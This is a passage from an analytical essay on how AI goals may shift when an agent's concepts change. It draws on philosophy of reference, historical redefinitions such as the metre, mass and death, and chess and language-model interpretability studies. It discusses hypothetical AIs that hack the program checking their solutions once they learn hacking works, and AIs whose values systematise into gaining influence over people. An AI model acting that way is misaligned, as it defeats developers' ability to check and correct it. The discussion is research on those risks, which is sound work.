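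People could decide what the AI learns, but they would need to understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's knowledge, and the work would go little faster than if people did it themselves. If they approved whatever the AI asked to learn, the AI would still be directing its own learning.

Learning can unsettle a goal because training rewards behaviour, and different combinations of goals and beliefs can produce the same behaviour. In one of Barnett and Gillen's examples, an AI solves puzzles, and its developers penalise it for hacking the program that checks its solutions. They hope it will come to regard hacking as wrong, but training might instead leave it with the false belief that hacking doesn't work. The AI behaves well until it learns that hacking does work, and then it hacks the checker. Learning hasn't changed what this AI wants, and the AI never had the goal its developers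 intended. For the developers, this is as bad as if its goal had changed.

In other examples, what the agent wants does change. An AI that takes its goal from each puzzle's description might come across text that resembles one during a long project and adopt a new goal from it. Barnett and Gillen also think an AI that builds new models of its environment is especially vulnerable, because it will consider outcomes that its training never rewarded or penalised.

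These mechanisms are plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how common any of them would be. Barnett and Gillen rely on the claim that a goal can go wrong in many ways, any one of which is enough. That supports their word "default" only if small errors in a goal usually matter. They argue for this separately, on the grounds that such an AI would have great power. Several of the mechanisms also require only new facts. The AI in the puzzle example could learn that hacking works without acquiring any new concepts.

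### Old values as special cases

New concepts can also change what an agent wants even when its old goals were clear. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to represent its old values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. He compares this to how physicists came to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about total welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and overrides others.

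Ngo thinks an AI might start with values such as developing emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy, and then systematise them into the goal of gaining influence over people. Another AI might combine obedience and human morality into the goal of doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting. He thinks the results of this process are hard to predict but not always harmful.

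Simplicity favours replacing many values with one, while what Ngo calls conservatism favours keeping the values the agent already has. He argues that one should measure simplicity relative to the concepts the agent already uses to predict the world. This part of the theory is important for ontology shifts because a new concept can make a new value simpler to represent. An agent without the concept of influence has no short way to represent "gaining influence", but once it learns that concept through research, this single value can cover several old ones.

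The agent might still not be inclined to make the change. People rarely try to systematise their taste in food, and Ngo expects early general-purpose AI systems to be more conservative than people, because they have less need to economise on memory and data. He also describes the opposite process, where a broad value such as acquiring resources narrows to acquiring money if money is the only resource in the later stages of training. When he wrote the post, he had no example of an AI systematising even its beliefs at this high level, so his account of values is a hypothesis about future systems.

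### What evolution can and can't show

Pessimists often support such hypotheses with an analogy to evolution. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people used the intelligence it gave them to invent contraception. They argue that once an AI becomes capable enough, its goals will likewise diverge from what its training selected for.

Quintin Pope argues that this is no evidence about AI. Evolution makes roughly one update per generation, whereas a brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years. For most of history, nearly all of that learning was lost when the person died. Once culture could pass on even one part in ten thousand of it, people accumulated knowledge about 100,000 times faster than evolution did. AI developers don't run a slow process that repeatedly throws away the results of a much faster one, so they have no reason to expect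 the same sudden jump.

He also rejects the part of the analogy about values. Each person's brain learns its values during that person's own life, so modern people didn't carry values learned on the savannah into cities. Comparing ancient and modern people is therefore like comparing two separately trained systems, and it can't show what happens when one trained system is put in a new situation.

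This is a strong objection to the analogy, and Byrnes accepts much of it. He replaces evolution with an imaginary designer who writes the brain's learning algorithm and its innate drives, then goes away for 100,000 years. If she returned to find that people had replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule, her reaction would depend on whether she cared about DNA or about heredity in general, and she may never have considered the difference. The story doesn't rely on facts about evolution because it repeats the problem of the designer who asked for the third cell. But real developers, unlike this designer, can test a system, inspect it and correct it while it runs, and Byrnes agrees that this makes a big difference.

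Pope thinks that training a model to act a certain way in certain circumstances mainly makes it act similarly in similar circumstances. He also expects alignment methods to mostly keep working as AI systems improve, since engineers have adapted them to new designs before. One reader replied that those methods were mild and the improvements small. An ontology shift adds a difficulty because it can change which circumstances the model treats as similar. Pope sees more risk in AI systems repeatedly refining their own training data, which could lead them away from values compatible with ours, but he thinks developers can manage this.

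### A wish to help, and what people meant

The optimists' best general argument is that people can have preferences about things well beyond what they know how to do. Byrnes, who sets out this argument before questioning it, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes anyone making one. If an AI had an equally robust wish to help people, it could apply that wish to abilities it acquired later, and ask when it was unsure. A forum reader added that goals stated in concepts should extend to new situations better than goals tied to simple sensations, as evolution had to make ours.

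The super-plague is an easy case, though, because the method is new but the outcome is familiar. Anyone who understands death can object to a plague without understanding virology. The argument is less helpful when the outcome is hard to describe in the old concepts, as with a model whose statements match one finer kind of belief but not another. Byrnes asks whether an AI's motivation would remain robust while its ontology kept changing, and he says that evidence from today's systems can't settle this because they haven't undergone that kind of change.

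An agent could also aim at what its principals, the people it acts for, meant. Its goal would then be "do what the people who asked for honesty had in mind" rather than "make this model honest" under some definition of honesty. When the researcher splits the concept of belief, this goal stays the same, and only the researcher's best guess about how to achieve it changes. *Ah Motiva 2* similarly describes a corrigible agent as one that regards its own goals as proxies, left by people who were attempting something difficult and may have made mistakes. Aiming at what the principals meant answers the fifth step of Benson-Tilsen's argument better than the conservative rule does. The agent still has to make the free choices in the translation, but it makes them as estimates of its principals' wishes and can withdraw them if the principals disagree.

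Developers would still have to train this goal into the system, and Barnett and Gillen's doubts about training apply to it as much as to any other goal. The goal also contains concepts, including "person" and "meant", that a later ontology shift might disturb. Sometimes the agent would have nothing to estimate, because the principals never had the new cases in mind.

The agent could then ask what they think now. In the honesty example, the researcher would show some of the ambiguous changes to the person who gave the instruction and let her decide. She would be extending her own goal, which is surely better than having the AI do it for her. But she would need the researcher to explain the three finer concepts and why their differences matter. Byrnes points out that choosing which facts are relevant and which comparisons are fair already involves values. For example, if the researcher describes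 the internal representation as what the model "really thinks", she will probably choose that one.

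## History: what people did when science redefined the terms of their goals

People have often had to work out what an old goal required after science changed the concepts in it. De Blanc recommended studying how they do this, and the metre, mass, death and biological species are well-documented cases. These cases also bear on a philosophical dispute about whether a word keeps referring to the same thing when theories change. If it does, an old goal has a correct translation that learning more about the world should reveal; otherwise, somebody has to choose one.

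### Kripke and Putnam against Kuhn

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that many words do keep their referents. *The language of science* (Sankey, 2000) explains their view with the example of naming a baby. The parents name the child, other people learn the name from them, and later speakers refer to the same person because a chain of speakers connects them to the original naming. Words for substances work similarly. Someone points at a glass of water and intends to name whatever kind of stuff is in it. The stuff is H₂O, so the word refers to H₂O even when the speaker has never heard of hydrogen.

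Putnam supported this with a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is made of a different chemical, XYZ. People there call it "water" and describe it exactly as we describe ours. Putnam concluded that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, so a speaker's beliefs about a substance don't determine which substance the word refers to. If he was right, a goal can keep its target when the science behind its terms changes. An agent told in 1750 to keep a tank full of water could learn modern chemistry and still have the same target.

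The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, used the same example against them. Chemists in 1750 regarded being liquid as essential to water, and they started to treat ice, water and steam as one substance only in the 1780s. "H₂O" therefore covers more than "water" did, and a tank full of ice would satisfy the translated goal. Translating "water" as "liquid H₂O" would exclude the ice, but then two properties matter, and Kuhn asks why it should stop at two. Is heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each have an extra neutron, really water? He concluded that a word has a fixed referent only while the system of categories around it lasts. When that system changes, scientists in effect name things again, several at a time.

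The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives an example from Thomas Kuhn. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and afterwards they did the reverse. An astronomer who had set out to chart every planet would have had to remove the sun from his list and add the earth.

Kuhn admitted that "gold" works very nearly as Kripke and Putnam said, because the samples people call gold have hardly changed. Sankey accepts that reference can change, but thinks it changes less than Kuhn supposed. Anyone assessing a particular goal therefore has to ask whether its terms still refer to nearly the same things, as "gold" does, or to different things, as "planet" does.

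### The metre

From 1889 the metre was the length of a particular bar of platinum and iridium. In 1960 the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), where governments agree on units, replaced the bar with a wavelength of light from krypton-86. In 1983 it redefined the metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second.

Anyone whose goal was to cut a beam two metres long could carry on as before, because the delegates had made sure of it. The CGPM's *Definition of the metre* (1983) notes that even the best krypton metre was uncertain by four parts in a billion and that the new definition caused "no appreciable discontinuity". Four parts in a billion is four millionths of a millimetre in a metre. The delegates kept the value for the speed of light that they had recommended in 1975. If they had rounded the time light takes to travel a metre to 1/300,000,000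 of a second, the metre would have shrunk by 0.7 millimetres and every accurate ruler would have been wrong. They also allowed laboratories to go on using krypton lamps.

A few goals did not survive the redefinition of their terms. Before 1983 a physicist could try to measure the speed of light in metres per second to one more decimal place. Since then the speed has been exact by definition, and the same experiment would only test her measurement of length. The bar that once defined the metre is still stored under the conditions specified in 1889, according to *metre*, a short history of the unit by the BIPM, the bureau that looks after the bar. Because the bar no longer defines the unit, one can now sensibly ask whether it is a metre long.

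This case favours Kripke and Putnam. Kripke, who used the bar as an example, thought it only picked out a certain length, which the bar might not have had if someone had heated it. On that view, the later definitions pick out the same length by better means. But the word "metre" kept its referent because a committee compared the old and new standards and chose a number that made them agree. An AI researcher could do the same whenever an old quantity and its replacement agree to within the error of the old measurements and no goal needs more precision than that. This is probably true of a great many goals in engineering, but it isn't true of "belief" in the honesty example, because the replacements there measurably disagree.

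### Mass

In Newton's physics, a body's mass is the same however fast the body moves, and its momentum is its mass times its velocity. Einstein's special theory of relativity implies that no single quantity has both properties. Rest mass, m, is the same at every speed. Relativistic mass, M, gives the momentum when multiplied by the velocity, but it grows as the body speeds up:

M = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

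Here v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. At 0.6c, the square root is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so a body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg. Someone who knew only Newton's physics might have given the instruction "keep the mass under 1.1 kg". This body's rest mass is within that limit, but its relativistic mass is over it.

Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there is no fact about which of the two modern quantities Newton meant by "mass". Yang (2021), in *Do Kuhn's Cases of the Theory-Change from Newtonian to Einsteinian Physics Support...*, sets out Field's reasoning. Newton's two claims about mass can't both be true, but each is true of one of the modern quantities, and nothing Newton said or did makes one claim more central than the other. Field concluded that Newton's word "mass" referred partly to each quantity.

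He later gave a more everyday version in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Before anyone distinguished mass from weight, people used "heavier than" for both. Suppose A is on the moon and has more mass than B, which is on earth, but weighs less. There is no fact about whether A is heavier in the old sense. But if A has more mass and weighs more, it is definitely heavier, whichever was meant.

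By the same reasoning, the 1.1 kg limit is still clear for nearly everything its author could have had in mind. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg complies on both readings until it reaches about 0.417 times the speed of light. In an airliner, its relativistic mass exceeds its rest mass by less than a billionth of a gram. A body with a rest mass of 1.2 kg breaks the limit on both readings at any speed. An agent that acted only where the readings agreed would therefore rarely need to stop.

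Above 0.417 of the speed of light, the agent would need to know the reason for the limit. If a magnet has to bend the body's path, momentum matters, and relativistic mass is the useful reading. If the material is expensive, the limit should apply to rest mass. Pärnpuu counts this shift among the hardest for an AI system, since neither logical connections between the theories nor further observations are enough to reinterpret "mass", and the agent would have to understand the theory. That seems wrong for this goal, because the formula relates rest mass and relativistic mass exactly, and an agent could understand relativity completely and still not know why somebody wanted the limit.

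The person who set the limit might not know which reading she meant either. Kuhn describes two ways students can learn Newton's concept of mass. Some learn it through the law of acceleration (force equals mass times acceleration) and then discover the law of gravity as a fact about the world. Others learn it through the law of gravity and then discover the law of acceleration. The two groups agree about every measurement as long as Newton's theory works. But if the moon's orbit didn't fit the theory, the first group would be willing to revise the law of gravity and the second the law of acceleration, because each would treat the law it started with as part of what "mass" means. Two people could likewise give an AI system the same instruction and discover only after an ontology shift that they had meant different things.

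No committee settled the meaning of "mass". Einstein advised in a 1948 letter that it was better to use only rest mass, and some influential textbooks did so. Vargas, in *Implicaciones filosóficas del abandono del concepto del “masa relativística”*, finds that physicists now seem to have largely given up relativistic mass. But rest mass lacks some properties that people expected of mass. Multiplying it by velocity doesn't give the momentum, and the rest masses of a system's parts don't always add up to the rest mass of the system. Two bodies that fly apart in opposite directions at 0.6 of the speed of light, each with a rest mass of 1 kg, form a system with a rest mass of 2.5 kg.

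Yang thinks the physicists' preference undermines Kuhn, who had treated relativistic mass as the successor to Newton's concept. He proposes that the old word "mass" refers to a single four-part quantity, the energy–momentum vector. One of its components is the relativistic mass, and its magnitude is the rest mass. This elegantly shows that the theories are continuous, but it doesn't help with the limit, because 1.1 kg is one number and somebody still has to choose whether to compare it with the component or the magnitude.

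This case is a problem for both theories of reference. On Kripke and Putnam's account, we would expect "mass" to have a single referent, but there are two equally good candidates. Kuhn held that the old and new terms can't be translated into each other, but most old statements about mass remain true whichever candidate we choose. But he was right that translators sometimes have to choose which features of an old concept to keep, and that they can't settle the choice by learning more physics.

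### Death

Doctors have long had a duty to treat the living and not to remove a vital organ from anyone who isn't dead. For most of history it hardly mattered what "dead" meant, because when heartbeat, breathing or brain function stopped for good, the other two soon stopped too. In terms of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, death was close to a natural latent. This changed in the mid-twentieth century, when mechanical ventilators made it possible for a patient's heart to keep beating for days or longer after the brain had permanently stopped working.

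In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee, made up mostly of doctors but with a lawyer, a theologian and a historian, proposed that such patients should count as dead. *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* gave two reasons, the burden on families, hospitals and the patients themselves, and the controversy that outdated criteria could cause over obtaining organs for transplants. In 1981 a US presidential commission recommended a model law under which people are dead if either their circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. Most states adopted it or something similar.

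New facts about the body couldn't have settled this, because people could agree that a patient's heart was beating and that she would never wake up, and still disagree about whether a surgeon might take her heart. The answer depends on why it is wrong to take organs from the living. People who think the rule protects anyone with some chance of conscious life can easily accept the brain criterion, but for people who think it protects living human bodies, the criterion removes some of that protection. The Harvard committee chose between these views, and one of its stated reasons concerned the interests of third parties. Critics have been suspicious of the committee on grounds like these, and an AI researcher would deserve similar suspicion if it redefined honesty partly because the new definition made its work easier.

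The new reading also stayed in use after the main argument for it failed. The presidential commission had reasoned that without a functioning brain the body stops working as an integrated whole. Doctors then reported patients who met the brain criterion but whose bodies, with support, healed wounds and in some cases sustained a pregnancy for weeks. In *Controversies in the Determination of Death* (2008), the President's Council on Bioethics acknowledged this problem, but most of its members kept the criterion and defended it with a different argument.

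Some people never accepted the change. Since 1991 New Jersey has barred doctors from declaring patients dead by the brain criterion if doing so would violate the patients' religious beliefs. In 2013 doctors in California declared a thirteen-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead by that criterion. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where she was legally alive until 2018, and each state issued a death certificate for her.

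Kuhn's account of new categories fits the case of death better than Kripke and Putnam's view does. Kuhn considers what naturalists should have said when they first came across an animal that lays eggs and suckles its young. Eventually they could call it a mammal, but by then what it meant to be a mammal had changed. Much the same had happened to what it meant to be dead by the time doctors could call a patient with a beating heart dead. One could defend Kripke and Putnam by arguing that "death" always referred to some underlying process that doctors are still trying to identify, but nobody has found a process that the two sides would accept as decisive.

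### Species

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 is meant to save species from extinction, but biologists don't agree on what a species is. The biological concept, associated with Ernst Mayr, defines a species as a group of populations that can interbreed with one another but not with other groups. The phylogenetic concept, which became popular in the 1980s, defines it roughly as the smallest group with a shared ancestry that has inherited traits distinguishing it from other groups. Two populations that look different but interbreed whenever they meet may be one species by Mayr's definition and two by the other.

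*The Impact of Species Concept on Biodiversity Studies* (Agapow et al., 2004) compared published classifications of the same organisms under both kinds of concept and found 48 per cent more species under the phylogenetic one. This may overstate the typical difference, since biologists are more likely to reclassify groups they already suspect need splitting. The gap could be larger for birds. *How Many Kinds of Birds Are There and Why Does It Matter?* (Barrowclough et al., 2016) estimated about 18,000 species, compared with the usual count of 9,000 to 10,000.

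A change in the concept of a species can cause animals to be classed as threatened even if their numbers haven't fallen. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the best-known list of threatened species, classes a species as vulnerable if it has fewer than 1,000 mature individuals. A stable species with 2,400 would not qualify on numbers alone, but if taxonomists split it into three species of 800, all three would. The same conservation budget would then have to cover more species. If a fixed budget had been shared equally among 100 species and the number rose to 148, each would get about a third less.

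The American law partly avoids this problem because it defines "species" to include subspecies and, for vertebrates, distinct populations. Splitting one vertebrate species into two therefore makes less legal difference than it otherwise would, since the government could already have protected each population separately. But officials have to decide which populations are distinct enough, and opponents can challenge those decisions in court. Merging species can still seriously threaten their protection. Biologists argued for decades over whether the red wolf was a species or a hybrid of grey wolves and coyotes, and its protection was at stake. In 2019 a National Academies panel, set up at Congress's request, concluded that it was a species.

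Kuhn's view fits this case best, even though defenders of Kripke and Putnam's theory often use tigers as an example. Pointing at a tiger doesn't specify whether one is naming a subspecies, a species or all big cats. Sankey describes this as a general difficulty for the theory, since every sample belongs to many kinds at once. Genes don't remove the difficulty, because, as Kuhn observes, members of one species differ genetically, and biologists decide how much difference to allow by looking at properties such as the ability to interbreed. Which property should count for conservation depends on what people want to conserve, and the lawmakers behind the act could reasonably have wanted to conserve distinct lineages, working ecosystems or animals that the public would miss.

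### How far the cases apply to AI research

These changes were slow. The metal bar defined the metre for 71 years, and krypton defined it for another 23. Physicists took decades to settle on rest mass, and the dispute about death is still going on. The AI researchers in Chen and colleagues' experiments worked for at most 48 hours at a time. If a later system revised its concepts several times during such a run, it would make all the choices before people could discuss them.

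The changes were also public, and people who disliked them had some way to resist. The CGPM published its reasons with its decision. Religious families in New Jersey obtained an exemption, and landowners and conservation groups can both sue the government over a listing. This didn't guarantee good decisions, but people could usually understand the old and new concepts well enough to argue about them. That may not be true of concepts that an AI system develops for its own use.

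Historians know about these cases because somebody noticed that a term had become unclear and left a record in a resolution, a committee report or a lawsuit. People have presumably reinterpreted other goals without noticing, and those cases would be much harder to find. This is another reason not to be reassured by how well some of the known cases went.

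## Experiments: machine concepts that people do not have

People could argue about the brain criterion for death because doctors could explain it in terms most people already knew. An AI system might develop concepts that nobody can explain as easily. If its goal came to depend on these concepts, people would have to learn them before they could check what the system was pursuing. Researchers have begun to test whether machines form such concepts and whether people can learn them.

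### Finding new concepts in a chess program

AlphaZero, a program built by DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that many human chess concepts nonetheless correspond to patterns in the network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025; preprint 2023).

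They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, the numbers that a layer of the network computes for each position. To find one, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with an inferior line from the same position. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations t moves into the inferior one. The concept vector v solves this problem:

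minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position, so the constraint requires at least as much of the concept at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of the inferior line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, leaves most entries at zero, so the concept depends on few activations. A vector of zeros satisfies the formula as printed, so a working version has to require some positive difference. Schut and colleagues add constraints from inferior lines that branch off later, and reverse the inequality for plans meant to prevent something. They then use other positions that satisfy the constraints for the same v as puzzles to illustrate the concept.

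Many vectors found this way represent familiar ideas or fit only one position. To favour advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61 per cent against the weaker.

Schut and colleagues then tested whether each concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the teacher's move on fewer than a fifth of the concept's puzzles. It trained on some of the puzzles and was then tested on others it hadn't seen. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

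The novelty test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so fewer than one in fifty of the original candidates passed both tests. Schut and colleagues found the main directions in the network's activations separately for AlphaZero's games and for grandmasters' games. They kept a concept if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the same number of directions from the grandmasters' games, however many were used. The test is probably biased towards finding concepts novel, because the vectors came from AlphaZero's games. It also can't rule out that grandmasters know an idea but rarely get to play it.

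### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each test. They first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

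| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which is about right. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. If the changes are whole numbers averaging 0.85, with eight positive, three zero and two negative, the standard error must be at least 0.32. The gain is then less than three standard errors from zero, not seven as the reported error implies. A cruder check uses only the ten concepts on which results changed: if each had been equally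 likely to go up or down, eight or more would have gone up about one time in eighteen.

Even if the grandmasters really improved, learning these concepts may not be the reason. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may just have prompted them to consider stranger moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. But the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who trained on random AlphaZero positions, the kind of comparison that made the AI students' results convincing.

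It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated to that same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which later let AlphaZero give up its queen for a bishop and a knight. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, but they admit it isn't obvious what unites its puzzles from AlphaZero's perspective. A person can apparently learn to apply a machine's concept a little better without being able to define it.

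Another chess network seems to move away from human concepts in its deeper layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. It could also mean that the deeper layers discard information that is no longer needed once the move is nearly determined.

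### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters could learn from examples because every puzzle came with a move to find. People who want to discuss a machine's concept, or use it in an instruction, also need a word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that existing words are misleading names for such concepts. If researchers find a pattern in a model that roughly tracks whether a text is positive or negative and call it "sentiment", they may assume that it matches the human concept. A new word would remind them that the two probably differ.

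A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers add a new word, or neologism, and put it in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". They pair each request with one response that shows the intended concept and another that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new word's embedding to make the first kind of response more likely, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

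One of the new words stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma, a small Google model, mostly said 5 or 7. After 100 tries, it had only about a 20 per cent chance of having hit a randomly chosen number, whereas random guessing has a 69 per cent chance after ten. Adding the new word made the guesses much more varied.

Another word was meant to capture what Gemma itself rates as good. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each question, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the training pairs. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds instead of giving the bad recipe a person would expect. Gemma often gave its lowest scores to refusals. The effect on scores was modest, with "extremely good" responses averaging 3.8 out of 5 and "extremely not good" ones averaging 3.2.

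In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, each new word closed 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples. Six of the words closed between 95 and 105 per cent of the gap, but the word for long answers closed only 36 per cent.

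They also asked Gemma what the new words meant. To check its explanations, they replaced the new word in the prompt with the explanation and measured whether Gemma behaved similarly. Longer descriptions, which a second model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83 per cent of the gap on average. Gemma's most common one-word synonyms closed 25 per cent.

Some of the synonyms seemed to work only for machines. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a new word trained to produce one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model that had never encountered the neologism, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues conclude that the two models share a meaning of "lack" that people don't have.

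The evidence for hidden meanings is weaker than this example suggests. "Lack" closed about 65 per cent of Gemma's gap, but asking for "a text answer" closed 60 per cent, even though "text" is not a synonym for brevity. "A record answer" had no effect, so not every odd word shortens the response. Other synonyms may be left over from the start of training. The neologism for answers that overuse the word "like" began with the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which closed more than 5 per cent of the gap.

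A good score on the substitution test doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. For the word that produced deliberately wrong answers, the compiled description was an instruction to be unhelpful, misspell words or reply with random characters. It scored 127 per cent, or about 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, compared with 7.6 for the training examples. But it misdescribed the concept, because someone can give a wrong answer without doing any of those things, for example by saying that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

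Later work suggests that the technique is useful. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that neologisms steered a model better than a common method of light retraining when both used the same data and settings. The model sometimes invented new words of its own when asked about a neologism. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trained new words from definitions alone. Using the new word for hallucination (stating made-up facts) increased that behaviour, and negating the word reduced it.

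Most of these words name concepts people already have, such as brevity and flattery. One exception in the study by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues was a word for responses that a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability to, a property nobody can define in ordinary terms. The trained word produced such responses 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the researchers put examples in the prompt. This shows that people can use a word to invoke a machine's concept, but the experiments didn't test whether people can learn to recognise the concept.

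### Whether networks converge

People would have much less to learn if capable systems all developed the same concepts. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that models converge towards a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in design or learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. Huh and colleagues tested this by measuring whether models place similar items close together, according to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025).

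Researchers can't compare two models' representations number by number, because one model may use 1,000 numbers for each item and another 4,000. They compare relations between items instead. A local measure, mutual nearest neighbours, lists the k items closest to a given item in each model and works out what fraction the lists share:

overlap = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours ÷ k)

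If six of the ten nearest neighbours of "violin" are the same in both models, the overlap for that item is 0.6. With 1,000 items, the overlap between two unrelated models would average about 0.01.

A global measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses every pair of items. It makes a table of pairwise similarities for each model, adjusts both tables for their averages, and scores how well they match on a scale from 0 to 1. The two measures can give different results because two models can place the same items close together but differ in how far apart they place larger groups of items.

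*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) found that raw similarity scores can be misleading. Representations with more numbers per item can look more similar by chance. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours larger models because they have more layers to choose from. Two 50-layer models offer 2,500 pairs, compared with 100 for two ten-layer models. To correct for these effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer corresponded between models, and used the remaining similarity as a baseline. After this correction, the trend towards greater global similarity in larger models largely disappeared, but their representations still matched more closely on which items were neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

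The disappearance of the global trend may itself be an artefact. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to the best match among layers can make the trend disappear, and they conclude that global convergence is still an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for some sort of convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

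Models could also agree for reasons unrelated to how the world is. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Their representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, and the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input. Untrained models had a CKA of 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from shared design. CKA is a global measure, so its problems apply to these figures too. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the agreement may reflect chance correlations rather than a shared reality.

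The best-supported result, agreement between models about which items are most similar, is useful for translating between models but doesn't determine how a goal applies. Two models could agree on the ten statements most similar to a particular lie and still place the boundary between lies and honest mistakes differently, and someone who wants an honest model needs to know where that boundary is. The comparisons are also mostly between machines, and several machines could share a concept that people lack.

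### From chess motifs to research concepts

AlphaZero's concepts didn't change what it means to win at chess, because the rules define checkmate. They did conflict with a proxy for winning, the points players assign to pieces. A queen counts as nine points and a bishop and knight together as six, so AlphaZero's sacrifice of a queen for those two pieces looked like a loss of three. A player who learns why the sacrifice works can stop relying on the points in such positions and still want to win, then use game results to check whether this was a good idea. An AI researcher that replaces the concept of belief has no test like checkmate for whether the models it trains have become more honest.

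The grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from a small set of puzzles, so the study doesn't show how many of the rejected concepts people could have learned. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes concepts people already understand from those they could understand with the right explanation, and suggests that AI concepts may all belong to the second group. The chess results are slight evidence for this, but even after being taught the concepts, some of the best players in the world disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the new puzzles. A supervisor who understood a research concept no better than that couldn't reliably check how an AI system applied it to a goal.

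Research concepts may be easier to teach in one respect, because an AI researcher could explain them in words and answer questions, whereas the grandmasters had only AlphaZero's lines of play. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes teaching people this way, then testing whether they can predict how the machine's concept applies to new examples. In the honesty example, the AI researcher could give its supervisor fifty statements by a model and ask her which ones match the model's internal representation of what is true. If she got them all right, she would have learned the concept as the machine uses it, but she would still have to decide whether it was what she meant by honesty.

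## Experiments: whether learned goals extend to cases outside their original concepts

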